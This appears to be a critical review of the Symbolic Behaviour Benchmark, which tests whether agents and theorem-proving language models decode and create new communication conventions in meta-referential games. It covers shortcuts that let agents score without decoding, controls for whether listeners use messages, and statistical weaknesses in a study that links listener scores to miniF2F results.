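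To make this inference, the listener must know that the first place stands for the instrument, the second for the sport and the third for the vegetable. Without knowing this, a listener who had seen only the first game could take 8 to mean piano, swimming or eggplant. The rule-based speaker keeps this arrangement in every episode, so a listener can learn it once during training. Only the symbols and the values they stand for are new each time.

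A larger example episode in the benchmark has three attributes with 5, 5 and 3 values, which makes 75 meanings. Its supporting phase took 19 games, although five well-chosen games could have shown each of the 13 values at least once, because every game shows one value of each attribute. Even so, three quarters of the meanings had not yet appeared as targets when the querying phase began.

### Observations that hide their own structure

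The words in Denamganaï's example come from a version of the benchmark for language models. In the original, each attribute is a number between −1 and +1. The program divides this range into equal sections, one for each possible value of the attribute, and puts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each. To show a value, it draws a number from that value's distribution. The spread is between a twelfth and a sixth of the section's width, so the numbers for each value form a cluster separate from the next.

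An observation with three attributes is always a list of three numbers, however many values the attributes have. A listener that sees 0.25 for one attribute can't tell from that number alone which value it represents. The number falls in the second section if the attribute has three values, in the third if it has four, and in the fourth if it has five. The listener has to see several observations before it can tell how the numbers cluster.

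One-hot coding, a common alternative, would avoid this difficulty. It gives each value its own slot, with a 1 in the slot for the value present and 0s in the others. An episode whose three attributes have 5, 5 and 3 values then needs 13 slots, and one with two values per attribute needs six, so a single observation reveals how many values there are.

The designers describe the listener's task as a binding problem, in which the agent must combine information from separate observations to find out what the parts are. Denamganaï divides it into finding how many values each attribute has and finding which value a given number belongs to, and considers the second harder. Both matter for decoding. In the original benchmark, the rule-based speaker numbers the values of each attribute and uses the same few symbols in every position, so one symbol can stand for the third value of any attribute. If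 the numbering follows the order of the sections, that symbol covers the numbers from 0.33 to 1 for an attribute with three values, but from −0.2 to 0.2 for one with five.

To check that continuous observations pose a binding problem, the designers tested the memory of a single agent, without messages. The agent went through all the combinations in an episode twice. After each one, it had to report the value of a randomly chosen attribute. Only the second pass counted, since by then the agent had seen every combination once. Agents were much more accurate with one-hot observations than with continuous ones, and the designers attributed the gap to the binding problem.

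The gap may also come from how well the network handles numbers. A one-hot observation contains the answer, so the agent only has to remember it for one step. With continuous observations, the agent must also judge precisely which boundaries a number falls between, so a network that handles numbers badly would do worse even if it combined its observations well. Denamganaï later treated a language-model listener's poor number handling as a flaw in the benchmark and replaced the numbers with words. The program now draws its attributes from ten categories, such as metals and sports, and picks a few items from each.

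Denamganaï argues that the binding problem remains after this change, because the listener doesn't know in advance which items are in use. But the change removes much of the difficulty, because a listener can't confuse a carrot with a potato as it might confuse 0.31 with 0.35, and it can pair words with symbols one at a time without knowing how many values there are. Denamganaï's rule-based listener does this by tallying which word has gone with which symbol in which place. The word version is therefore mainly a test of learning and recombining new symbols, and much less a test of discovering what the values are.

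### What permutation prevents

Changing the number of values in each episode isn't enough to make agents learn a new code. Suppose two agents train together with a vocabulary of ten symbols and no permutation. They can cut the range from −1 to +1 into ten slices, each 0.2 wide, and give every slice a permanent symbol. The observation (−0.73, 0.41, 0.15) is then always "2, 8, 6". The listener checks whether its own numbers fall in those slices, and neither agent has to learn how many values an attribute has. The benchmark's designers call this a cheating language and compare it to an analogue-to-digital converter.

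In every episode, the game reassigns symbols to the slices in one of 3,628,800 possible orders, so the listener cannot use a permanent list of what each symbol means. The software's page, *Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark (S2B)*, describes this permutation as a setting that researchers can switch off to see how much a pair of agents would rely on a fixed code.

The permutation acts on the message after the speaker has sent it, though, so it puts no pressure on the speaker to change. Cope and Schoots confirmed this by testing the two roles separately on codes that a program had made up at random. To test the listener, they had the program play the speaker. To test the speaker, they replaced every symbol it sent in the teaching phase and checked whether its final message used the replacement. They also measured whether the speaker, left to itself, gave each observation its own symbol. A score of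 1 is perfect:

| Training | Listener follows a random code | Speaker follows a random code | Speaker's own code is unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols never altered | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Permutation of all five symbols | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutation, 30% of symbols | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Mutation, all symbols | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

With permutation, listeners learned to follow any code, but speakers followed only their own. Cope and Schoots devised mutation to make the speaker adapt as well. Each symbol sent in the teaching phase has a certain chance of changing into a different one, and the speaker has to keep track of the changes and use the new symbols afterwards. When the chance was 30%, this worked in both roles. When every symbol changed, the speakers followed the imposed codes perfectly but were poor at making their own, because in training the program had always made the code for them. Mutation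 needs extra training signals that reward consistency with the teaching phase, whereas permutation needs only the result of the game.

### Shortcuts that remain

Permutation only partly rules out the slices, because the speaker can keep a fixed code. A speaker that always names slices in the same way gives the listener ten unfamiliar symbols in each episode. The listener has to learn them from the feedback, so it does learn a new convention, but the pair can still succeed without finding out how many values each attribute has. The rule-based speaker prevents this because its symbols stand for the episode's values, not for fixed slices.

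Cope and Schoots describe another way agents could get around the permutation. Two agents that train together could agree to begin each episode by running through the whole vocabulary in a fixed order. The listener would see what each symbol had been changed to, and could then undo the relabelling and read later messages in a code the two already share. Their own game is too short for this, with three teaching steps and five symbols. A supporting phase of 19 games is long enough, since four messages of three symbols would cover a vocabulary of ten, and a wrong answer in that phase loses only the point for a right one.

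A listener might also memorise every possible code in training and use the examples only to recognise which one is in use. There are N!/(N−k)! ways to give k meanings different symbols from a vocabulary of N. This is only 60 in Cope and Schoots's experiments, so memorising is feasible there. With 20 symbols and 10 meanings it is about 670 billion, far more than the number of training episodes would be. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of learning new conventions when the vocabulary and the set of meanings are large.

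Permutation also doesn't prevent a listener from scoring well in same-or-different games while understanding only part of the message. Choi and colleagues encountered this weakness when their agents ignored shape. The benchmark's published pseudocode draws a non-matching observation from all the other meanings in the episode. In the illustrated episode, the three attributes have 5, 5 and 3 values. If half the games are matches, a listener that has decoded only the first attribute is right in every match and in 60 of the 74 possible mismatches, because only 14 other meanings share the target's first value. Its accuracy is about 90%. Decoding the first two attributes would give almost 99%.

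An agent can therefore score high with only a partial grasp of the code, so accuracy on mismatches that differ in a single attribute would be more informative than overall accuracy. Distractors also help, because the listener must then rule out several wrong candidates. The example settings on the *Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark (S2B)* page include three distractors.

### Is the listener using the message?

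In most referential games, the message is the listener's only source of information about the target, so a score above chance shows that the message conveyed some information about it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept success as an adequate measure for such games. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* treats the link between success and a shared code in these games as trivial. The difficulties both papers discuss arise mainly when agents can also act on the world, and so can succeed by other means.

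The pseudocode of the meta-referential game seems to let the listener answer some games without using the message. In the querying phase, the targets come only from the combinations set aside, while the non-matching observations come from the whole episode. A listener that sees a combination it remembers as a target from the supporting phase can therefore answer "different" straight away. In the illustrated episode, 19 of the 74 possible mismatches could be recognized this way. A listener that answered "different" to those and "same" to everything else would score about 63%, again if half the games are matches. If the software draws its mismatches as the pseudocode does, a score in the low sixties doesn't show that the listener decodes messages unless a control shows that the message affects its answers.

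Lowe and colleagues distinguish two things such a control might establish. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the other agent does, compared with receiving no message. Peters and colleagues define positive listening more loosely, to include an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. The stricter definition is more useful for a test of conventions, since a listener that disregards the message hasn't shown that it can decode it.

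Lowe and colleagues used games to show that signalling can occur without listening. In each round, two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed at random every round. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action. The mutual information between message and action was 0.20 with two available actions, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight.

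The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so no agent could benefit from sending an informative message. The figures were still much the same, at 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60. They fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02 when each agent used separate networks for its messages and its actions. The apparent announcements were a by-product of the shared network, which sorted situations by action internally, and this sorting also affected the messages. The receiving agents hardly reacted to the announcements because they could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table.

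Lowe and colleagues measured the reaction directly, with what they call the causal influence of communication. The experimenter takes a game, forces the message to each possible value in turn while keeping everything else the same, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change:

CIC = average over games of Σ_m Σ_a p(m) · p(a | m) · log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender would have chosen message m, and p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a given that message. p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the messages. If the message makes no difference, p(a | m) equals p(a) and the sum is zero. In these experiments, changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

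To test whether agents use the messages, Lowe and colleagues recommend training separate agents from scratch with and without a channel, or replacing one message with another that the agent might normally receive. They advise against switching the messages off after training to see whether the score drops, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. A row of zeros in place of a message can lower the score even of a network that never used the messages' content.

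Observing which symbols go with which actions can also miss real listening. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that always announces its action truthfully and a partner that always makes the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to a given announcement varies from round to round. Over many rounds, each message goes equally often with each reply, so the correlation is zero even though the partner relies on the message every time. Vocabulary permutation has the same effect. If symbol 8 means piano in one episode and eggplant in the next, a perfect listener's answers have no consistent relation to symbol 8 across episodes. Any measure of listening has to compare responses to different messages within the same episode, after the same examples.

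In a meta-referential game, an experimenter could make two changes. The first is to replace the message in a querying game with the message for a different combination. If the listener is using the message, its answer should change from "same" to "different". The second is to keep the original message but change the earlier examples, for instance by swapping the symbols for piano and oboe throughout the supporting phase. The answer should change here too, because the message now describes something else. A listener with a fixed code would react to the new message but not to the new examples, so only the second change tests whether it learned the code during the episode. Cope and Schoots's random codes apply this second test on a large scale, as does the benchmark when it permutes a rule-based speaker's symbols anew in every episode.

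## How well do agents decode a convention they have never met?

The Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark tests how well an agent decodes new conventions by making it the listener and using a fixed program as the speaker. The program uses a positional code, which Denamganaï and colleagues measured at 0.97 for topsim and 0.92 for posdis, so the code has very little irregularity. The symbols change in every episode, but the program never makes a mistake, which means a poor score must come from the listener.

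### Recurrent networks as listeners

The first listeners were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained by trial and error on five million observations. Each episode had three attributes with two to five values each. Early attempts went badly, so the designers also trained the networks to reproduce each observation from memory.

The designers then varied the number of exposures, meaning the minimum number of times each value appears in the supporting phase, and the number of appearances a meaning can have. With one appearance, a combination of values is always the same list of numbers, but with four or sixteen, the speaker and the listener may see different numbers for the same combination. The table gives the average accuracy in the querying phase over six training runs per setting, each from a different random starting point (a "seed"). Guessing gives 50%.

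| Appearances per meaning | One exposure | Two exposures | Four exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 62.0% | 61.8% |

Extra exposures helped only when each meaning had a single appearance. When appearances varied, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Denamganaï and colleagues attribute this to longer episodes, since more exposures mean more games, and LSTMs are known to be poor at combining information over long stretches.

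These scores reflect very little decoding. If half the games are matches, a listener that has decoded just one attribute scores at least 75%, even when that attribute has only two values. All nine averages are below 75%.

Seven of the nine scores are between 60% and 65%. A listener could score about that much without reading the messages, by rejecting combinations that it remembers as earlier targets. This shortcut gives higher scores as the supporting phase gets longer, and it gives 75% once half of the meanings have been targets. It would also be easiest when each meaning has only one appearance, because an old target then comes back as exactly the same numbers. The shortcut could therefore explain why extra exposures helped only in that row of the table. Replacing the messages in the querying phase would test this, but no such control is reported.

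Scores were much higher in an easier game, with two or three values per attribute, one exposure, one appearance and ten million observations. The LSTM reached 86.0%. The designers also tested two networks with more elaborate memories. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which uses an external memory to bind pieces of information together, reached 89.4% over three runs, and a network with a "dual-coding episodic memory" reached 81.9% over two.

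In this easier game, an agent that decodes one attribute would score between 76% and 86%, depending on the numbers of values, and one that decodes two would score between 91% and 97%. Even the best of the three networks did not reliably decode two attributes. The differences between the three networks are also small compared with the 24 points that the LSTM gained from the easier settings. Those settings combined fewer values with twice as much training, so it is unclear which of the two changes helped.

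The choice of memory mattered more in a version with three distractors. There, a differentiable neural computer, a network that reads from and writes to a separate store, stayed at chance even with the extra task of reproducing its observations. The LSTM rose above chance with that task, though only two runs of each network included it. The designers concluded that an agent must be able to recall earlier observations to make any progress, but that recall alone is not enough.

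### New symbols in a familiar arrangement

The rule-based speaker always arranges its messages the same way, so a trained listener only has to learn new symbols in each episode. Research on a related task suggests that trained networks may cope badly with a code that arranges its messages in an unfamiliar way.

The research concerns meta-learning for compositionality, a training method that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made prominent in 2023. In each episode, a network receives 14 phrases of a made-up language with their translations into strings of symbols. It must then translate new phrases without any change to its weights. The languages contain function words that act on the phrases around them. For instance, one placed between two phrases might swap the order of their translations.

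In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained two such networks. The transformer got 95.2% of the new phrases right and the LSTM got 87.8%. But 199 of the 200 test languages used only rule forms that had appeared in training, so the networks mainly had to attach new symbols to familiar rules.

The results were very different when the researchers changed the rules themselves. Both networks got more than 93% right on rules with two to eight output parts, all of which had occurred in training. The transformer got none right on rules with a single output part, which are simpler but had not occurred in training. It also applied familiar-looking rules unevenly. On seven-word phrases with the swapping rule, its accuracy was 74–78% when one side was a single word and 36–51% when both sides were longer.

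More examples could even reduce performance. A transformer trained with 15 examples per episode fell from 88% to 41% when the number of test examples rose from 25 to 40. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine structures they practised in training and do not infer rules in general.

An equivalent test for a trained listener in the referential game would pair it with a speaker whose arrangement never occurred in training, such as one that names the attributes in reverse order. Without such a test, even a perfect score would not show whether the listener could decode an unfamiliar arrangement.

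### The version for language models

A language model that has never played the game has to work out both the speaker's arrangement and the symbols from the text of the conversation. S2B-LM, which Denamganaï published in May 2026, is the version of the benchmark that replaces numbers with words and adds worked examples of how to reason about the messages.

The worked examples come from the rule-based listener, the program that tallies which word has gone with which symbol. Before each answer, it writes out three steps of reasoning in plain English. It first lists the pairings that the last game revealed. It then works out what message the speaker would have sent if the speaker had seen what the listener saw. Finally, it counts the places where the actual message matches this prediction, and answers "same" only if every place matches.

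In the episode that Denamganaï prints, the first message is [8, 5, 6]. The program has not learned any symbols yet, so it answers "same" by default, and the game then reveals that the speaker saw piano, swimming and eggplant. In the second game, the listener sees piano, golf and pepper, and the message is [8, 11, 13]. The 8 matches the symbol the program has for piano, but it has no symbol yet for golf or pepper. With only one match in three positions, it answers "different". The game then reveals that the speaker had also seen piano, golf and pepper, so the answer was wrong.

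A careful listener would have answered "same". The second symbol is not 5, so the sport is not swimming, and the third is not 6, so the vegetable is not eggplant. Nothing in the message counts against golf or pepper. On this evidence, "same" is right about 89% of the time if each attribute has four values and half the games are matches. The program instead treats an unknown word as a mismatch, and so loses three of the first five games in the printed episode.

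The flaw no longer matters in the querying phase, because every value has appeared by then. The program can predict every message in full, and a model that copied its procedure exactly would score 100%.

Since guessing gives 50%, Denamganaï reports an adjusted score that measures accuracy above chance:

adjusted score = max(0, (accuracy − 50) / (100 − 50)) × 100

An accuracy of 75% becomes 50, and anything at or below chance becomes 0. To find out what the changes to the benchmark contributed, Denamganaï tested one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, in three configurations with four seeds each. The model has seven billion parameters (weights) and specialises in mathematical proofs. The ± figures are standard errors:

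| Observations | Worked examples | Accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | None | 57.9% ± 5.7 | 15.8 |
| Words | None | 40.0% ± 8.5 | 0 |
| Words | Ten | 87.0% ± 4.1 | 74.0 |

The worked examples raised accuracy by 47 points, about five times the standard error of that difference. The other comparisons are much less certain. With only four seeds, neither 57.9% nor 40.0% is clearly distinguishable from guessing.

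Denamganaï concludes that both changes are necessary, but the results support only half of this. Words without examples were not enough, but no configuration combined numbers with worked examples, so the model might have done just as well without the words. In the one comparison that isolates the words, accuracy was lower with them than with numbers.

### Ten theorem provers

Denamganaï then tested ten theorem provers to find out whether they need the ability to decode new conventions. These provers are language models that write proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The measure of their mathematical skill was miniF2F, a benchmark whose 244 test problems range from school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad. A prover solves a problem if at least one of 32 attempts is a valid proof.

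Each prover took the listener test with eight seeds, ten worked examples and three to five values per attribute:

| Prover | Parameters (billions) | Listener accuracy | Adjusted score | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1 | 7 | 47.6% | 0 | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 7 | 56.0% | 12.0 | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 7 | 56.9% | 13.8 | 50.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 7 | 58.1% | 16.3 | 57.6% |
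| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 7 | 55.3% | 10.6 | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 7 | 89.8% | 79.6 | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 | 100% | 100 | 82.4% |
| Kimina-Prover | 72 | 97.4% | 94.8 | 84.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8 | 75.0% | 50.0 | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 32 | 65.2% | 30.4 | 88.1% |

The five provers that solved more than 75% of miniF2F are also the five with the highest listener scores. Picking five of the ten models at random would produce this match with probability 1 in 252, or 0.004. Denamganaï concludes that compositional learning behaviour is necessary for the hardest problems but not sufficient, since the model with the perfect listener score is not the best prover.

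The argument for this claim is that a hard proof often requires new intermediate statements and unfamiliar objects. A prover cannot have memorised these, so it must work out their meaning from context and combine them with what it knows. Easier problems can be solved with familiar steps and many attempts. The analogy with the game is loose, because a new term in Lean normally comes with an explicit definition, while the listener in the game must infer a symbol's meaning from examples.

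Denamganaï ran another test before the one that gave p = 0.004, using all ten models. If decoding is necessary, few provers should combine a high miniF2F score with a low listener score. The test therefore added up how far each prover's miniF2F score exceeded its adjusted listener score, and compared the total with the totals from all 3,628,800 ways of pairing the two sets of scores. This gave p = 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Denamganaï then tested the top group, arguing that two thirds of the miniF2F problems are easy enough to hide the effect. That is a sensible reason, but a p-value of 0.004 from a second attempt is weaker evidence than the same value from a test planned in advance.

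The 75% cut-off may also have been chosen after the scores were known. No prover scored between 60.3% and 75.6%, so any cut-off in that gap produces the same two groups. Raising the cut-off to 80% changes the groups, and the same calculation on the printed scores then gives p = 0.033. At 83%, it gives p = 0.19. If decoding were strictly required for the hardest problems, the pattern should also hold at these higher cut-offs.

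It weakens mainly because of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the best prover of the ten, whose adjusted listener score is only 30.4. Its accuracy of 65.2% has a standard error of 6.4 points, and the next model down, Goedel-Prover-SFT, scored 58.1% with a standard error of 3.0. The perfect split between the groups depends on this gap, which is no larger than its standard error. A listener could also reach about 65% by recognising old targets, which is easier with words than with numbers, so the best prover may hardly be able to decode the messages.

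A total score on miniF2F is also a rough measure of performance on Olympiad problems. Only 80 of the 244 problems come from competitions, and some of those competitions are well below Olympiad level. A prover that scores above 75% must have solved at least 20 of the 80, but one that scores 60% may have solved just as many and missed more of the easier problems.

The ten models are also not independent of each other. Five descend from a single base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, and four of these five scored similarly low on both measures. The fifth, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, scored 89.8% as a listener and 75.6% on miniF2F. It has the same base model and size as the other four, so its later training must have made the difference. That training, which taught it to break theorems into smaller goals, could have improved both skills without either depending on the other. Denamganaï acknowledges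 that a shared cause of this kind could explain the whole pattern.

Model size is another possible shared cause. Denamganaï claims to have ruled it out, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a total of 725 billion parameters for the five best provers, which 71 of the 252 possible groups of five equal or exceed (p = 0.28). The sizes in the paper's own list of models add up to 790 billion for those five, and only six groups reach that total (p = 0.024). The five best provers are the four largest models and one of the six with seven billion parameters. Size therefore predicts which models are the best provers almost as well as the listener test does.

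The same part of the paper reports a second p-value for the listener scores, 0.012, based on 3 of the 252 groups matching or exceeding the observed total. The printed scores give 1 in 252. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.84 between listener scores and miniF2F, but the printed scores give 0.77. Perhaps the comparison with model size used an earlier set of scores. Either p-value would count as significant, so the discrepancy matters less than the choice of test and the mistake about size.

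A later abstract by Denamganaï tests cause and effect more directly. Denamganaï used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's reasoning on the listener test to find a direction in the network's internal activity associated with compositional learning, then suppressed activity along it while the model worked on the miniF2F problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The share of problems the model solved fell from 32.3% to 2.9%, although its output remained coherent. Suppressing a random direction by the same amount left the share at 31.9%.

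This is the best evidence for the claim because it shows that something the model uses in the listener test also matters for its proofs. It is less clear what that something is. The listener test also involves recalling earlier facts, working through steps in order and checking a result, all of which a prover needs whether or not it meets new symbols. A random direction probably has little to do with any of these, so a better comparison would be a direction taken from step-by-step reasoning about a task without new symbols.

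Another approach is to put the new symbols into the proofs themselves. Li's *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* does this with an obfuscated version of the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises on basic arithmetic. The identifiers are renamed, and the prover has to build its proofs from only the given axioms and definitions. Because this tests theorem proving directly, there is no need to argue that decoding messages resembles it.

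### Do the worked examples reveal an ability or supply it?

The use of worked examples is the most disputable step in S2B-LM, since the 7B model's score depends almost entirely on them. Denamganaï defends them by distinguishing competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does in a particular test. A system can have an ability that a test fails to bring out, a problem psychologists face with animals, which cannot be told the rules of an experiment. On this view, the model could already decode new codes, and the examples made clear what the task required.

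The models specialize in writing proofs, and a question about pianos and eggplants is very different from that task. Without examples, they may sometimes have failed because they misunderstood the question or answered in the wrong form. Their 40% accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing in a game with two possible answers, so it does not seem to measure decoding ability alone.

All ten provers received the examples, but five still scored within nine points of chance, so the examples alone are not enough. To succeed, a model needs some ability of its own, and it has to use pairings of symbols and words that it cannot have learned in training.

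Besides explaining the task, the examples show that each place in the message belongs to one attribute, which is the main thing a newcomer to the code would have to discover. They also give a complete decoding procedure and list many of the current episode's pairings, such as symbol 8 in the first place for piano. In the querying phase, the model only has to look up three words in the conversation, find the symbol recorded for each, and compare the result with the message. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a known method to new symbols, but weak evidence that it could have found the method itself.

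The competence argument also creates a problem for the claim about theorem provers. If a model can have an ability and still score low, the five weaker provers may be able to decode new conventions, and their scores cannot show that lacking this ability holds them back. Denamganaï considers whether ten examples were too few for some models, but thinks this unlikely because they were enough for models of very different sizes and families. Yet the five lowest scores all come from older models with seven billion parameters, which may simply be worse at following long worked examples. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the best prover, also scored low. Either this was a failure of performance, which would make the test unreliable, or the model lacks the ability and is the best prover without it.

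An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the model ten solved games with the correct answers but no reasoning. These would show the rules and the answer format but not the decoding procedure. If the 7B model still scored close to 87%, it could not have copied the method from the examples. If it fell to chance, the result would be ambiguous, since the model might have the ability but not use step-by-step reasoning.

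A second condition would deal with that case. The model would see the full worked examples for the usual positional code, then play new episodes with a speaker that names the attributes in a different order. The procedure in the examples compares the first symbol with the listener's first word, so a model that had merely copied it would fail when the first symbol named the vegetable. A model that could decode an unfamiliar convention would detect from the feedback that the positions had changed.

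## What does swapping the tested agent into the speaker role show?

A listener test measures whether an agent can learn a convention, but not whether it can create one. The Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark is meant to test both by also putting the same agent in the speaker role. As Denamganaï described the swap in 2026, the tested agent plays the listener opposite a rule-based speaker to measure receptivity, and the speaker opposite a rule-based listener to measure constructivity.

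So far, no one has published a score for an agent that played this benchmark as the speaker opposite a fixed listener. Denamganaï tested the ten theorem provers as listeners and left the speaker's role to future work. The software's page, *Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark (S2B)*, offers an environment for testing both abilities but gives no scores. The publication list in Denamganaï's mid-2026 curriculum vitae (Denamganaï, 2026) includes no later paper with a speaker test. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which both players learned at once, and it is hard to interpret.

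### Why the partner has to be fixed

When two agents learn together, a low score can mean that the speaker made a bad code or that the listener failed to learn a good one. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, worked out how the two faults add up. In their main case, the listener assigns a probability to every possible object, and the pair's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. On average, this loss is the sum of two terms:

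L = H(X | M) + average over messages m of D( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) )

X is the object and M is the message. The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object that remains for someone who knows the speaker's code perfectly. In the second term, which Rita and colleagues call the co-adaptation loss, ρ is the actual listener and ρ* is the best possible listener for this speaker, derived from the speaker's habits by Bayes' rule. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two listeners agree and grows as they differ more.

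The total loss can mislead because it doesn't distinguish a speaker's failure from a listener's. In Lewis's smallest game, suppose the speaker uses a perfect signalling system, but the listener gives each state a probability of one half whatever it hears. The loss is one bit, all in the second term, and the listener is at fault. If the speaker instead always sends A, and the listener sensibly gives each state a probability of one half, the loss is again one bit, but it is all in the first term and the speaker is at fault.

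If the speaker is a program with an unambiguous code, the first term is always zero, so any loss must come from the listener and the test isolates receptivity. The speaker test doesn't isolate a single ability in this way, because ρ* depends on the speaker's code and a tested speaker therefore affects both terms. It can lose points for an ambiguous code or for a clear code that the fixed listener reads badly.

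### A good code that the listener cannot read

A rule-based listener needs built-in assumptions about the codes it may receive. Without them, it could not use a few examples to interpret a new combination. Denamganaï describes no listener built for scoring speakers, but the program that writes the worked examples for the language-model version is a rule-based listener with explicit assumptions. It is designed for symbols that come in the same order as the attributes, and it checks each message against its own prediction.

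Suppose a speaker invents a code that names the vegetable first, then the sport, then the instrument. Each position still encodes exactly one attribute, so the topsim and posdis scores would both be perfect. The program, however, would record the symbol for pepper as a symbol for piano. Its predictions would match later messages only by accident, so it would answer "different" almost every time. If half the games are matches, the speaker would score about 50%, the same as a speaker that sent random symbols.

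A smaller case illustrates how much the program would miss. With two attributes of two values each and two-letter messages made of "a" and "b", there are 24 ways to give the four meanings different messages. In four of these codes, the letters give the values of the two attributes in the order the program requires, and in another four they give them in reverse order. In the other sixteen, one letter gives the value of one attribute and the other shows only whether the two values match. A listener that had learned the code could read any of the 24, but the program could read only the first four.

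A designer could let the program try every order of the attributes and keep the one that fits best. The test would then accept the four reversed codes. But a program that allows more codes needs more examples to choose between them, and one that allowed every possible code could never interpret a combination it hadn't seen. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which invented codes the test will accept.

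Training the speaker against the fixed listener would make the test fairer, because the speaker would gradually learn from the rewards which order the listener expects. But the listener would then have supplied part of the convention. Telling a language model the expected order in its instructions would have the same drawback, and would leave it only the symbols to choose.

A speaker could also pass this test without inventing a new code. The language-model version has ten categories of at most ten items, and its printed episode allows 15 symbols plus an end marker. A speaker could therefore give each item in a category a fixed symbol, reuse the same symbols across categories, and keep this dictionary for every episode. The rule-based listener would learn the dictionary again in each episode, and the pair would score well with or without vocabulary permutation. One remedy would be to allow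 the speaker a different random set of five symbols in each episode, so that it has to work out a code during the episode. Five symbols are enough for attributes with up to five values.

### Fresh listeners and structure scores

Researchers can train a new listener network instead of using a rule-based one. Rita and colleagues freeze the speaker and its original listener, then train a "probe" listener on the speaker's messages until it stops improving. The probe approximates ρ*, so its remaining loss estimates the first term of the sum, and the original listener's extra loss estimates the second. Training the probe doesn't require assuming that the first symbol names the first attribute, so the probe could learn the reversed code. This method takes a lot of computation because every measurement requires training another network.

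If the probe trains on every object, it can memorize the messages, and its score shows only whether the code is unambiguous. Testing it on combinations left out of training shows whether a newcomer could extend the code. The difference-and-sum code of Kharitonov and Baroni would pass the first test and fail the second. It was also slower to learn in their experiments, where an LSTM needed 20 passes through the training data, compared with 5 for the positional code, and a GRU, another recurrent network, needed 37, compared with 6.

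A fresh listener has its own biases, which come from its design and its task. When Kharitonov and Baroni had listeners output the difference and sum, the entangled code became the faster one to learn. In another experiment, listeners had to recover the coordinates of points on a plane. They learned about equally well whether the messages gave the coordinates themselves or the coordinates on axes rotated by 45 degrees, although every symbol in the rotated code mixes both coordinates.

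Studies of codes for numbers of objects also found that visible structure doesn't always make a code easier for fresh listeners to learn. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), new listeners that had to reconstruct a set of objects learned the agents' own codes faster than compositional ones, even though the researcher could see no pattern in the agents' codes. When listeners only had to select the right set, the two kinds of code were about equally easy to learn. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) measured learning separately in each role. Compositional codes were the quickest to learn in most conditions, but with one way of representing the objects, listeners learned the agents' own codes faster. Chaabouni and colleagues found that the advantage of compositional codes extended to new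 listeners with a different architecture from the original agents. A speaker test could use several kinds of fresh listener so that its result doesn't depend on one kind.

The other alternative is to score the structure of the code directly, without a listener. This takes little compute, but each measure detects a particular kind of structure. The benchmark's own rule-based speaker uses a code designed to be easy to decode, and it scores above 0.9 on topsim and posdis. It scores only 0.12 on bosdis because it uses the same symbols in every position, so the code would seem to have almost no structure if bosdis were the only measure.

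Neither method tests whether a partner can use the new convention within the same episode, because a structure score involves no partner and a fresh listener may need many passes through the data. A better test would use a listener that had practised on many kinds of code and could learn a new one from a few games. But Willkomm and colleagues found that networks trained in this way can fail on rule forms they never practised, so even this listener might fail to learn a good code whose rules differ from those it practised.

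### When both players have to learn

Denamganaï and colleagues tried the full task, in which the speaker has to make a new code in every episode while the listener learns it. Each episode had three attributes with two to five values each, and each meaning appeared four times. Both players were LSTMs with two additions designed for teams. One splits the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, and the other shows each agent, during training, what its partner would have done without random exploration.

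After training, the researchers froze the speaker's memory at the end of an episode and collected its message for every meaning, so that they could score the code. They also trained a fresh listener on that episode's meanings for 512 passes and tested it on held-out combinations. They repeated the experiment with at least one and at least two exposures to each value, using three seeds. The ± figures are standard deviations:

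| Measure | One exposure | Two exposures | Rule-based speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the querying phase | 53.6% ± 4.7 | 51.6% ± 2.2 | not applicable |
| Accuracy of a fresh listener | 50.6% ± 8.8 | 50.6% ± 5.8 | not reported |
| topsim | 0.30 ± 0.17 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.97 |
| posdis | 0.24 ± 0.21 | 0.14 ± 0.13 | 0.92 |
| bosdis | 0.26 ± 0.23 | 0.19 ± 0.17 | 0.12 |

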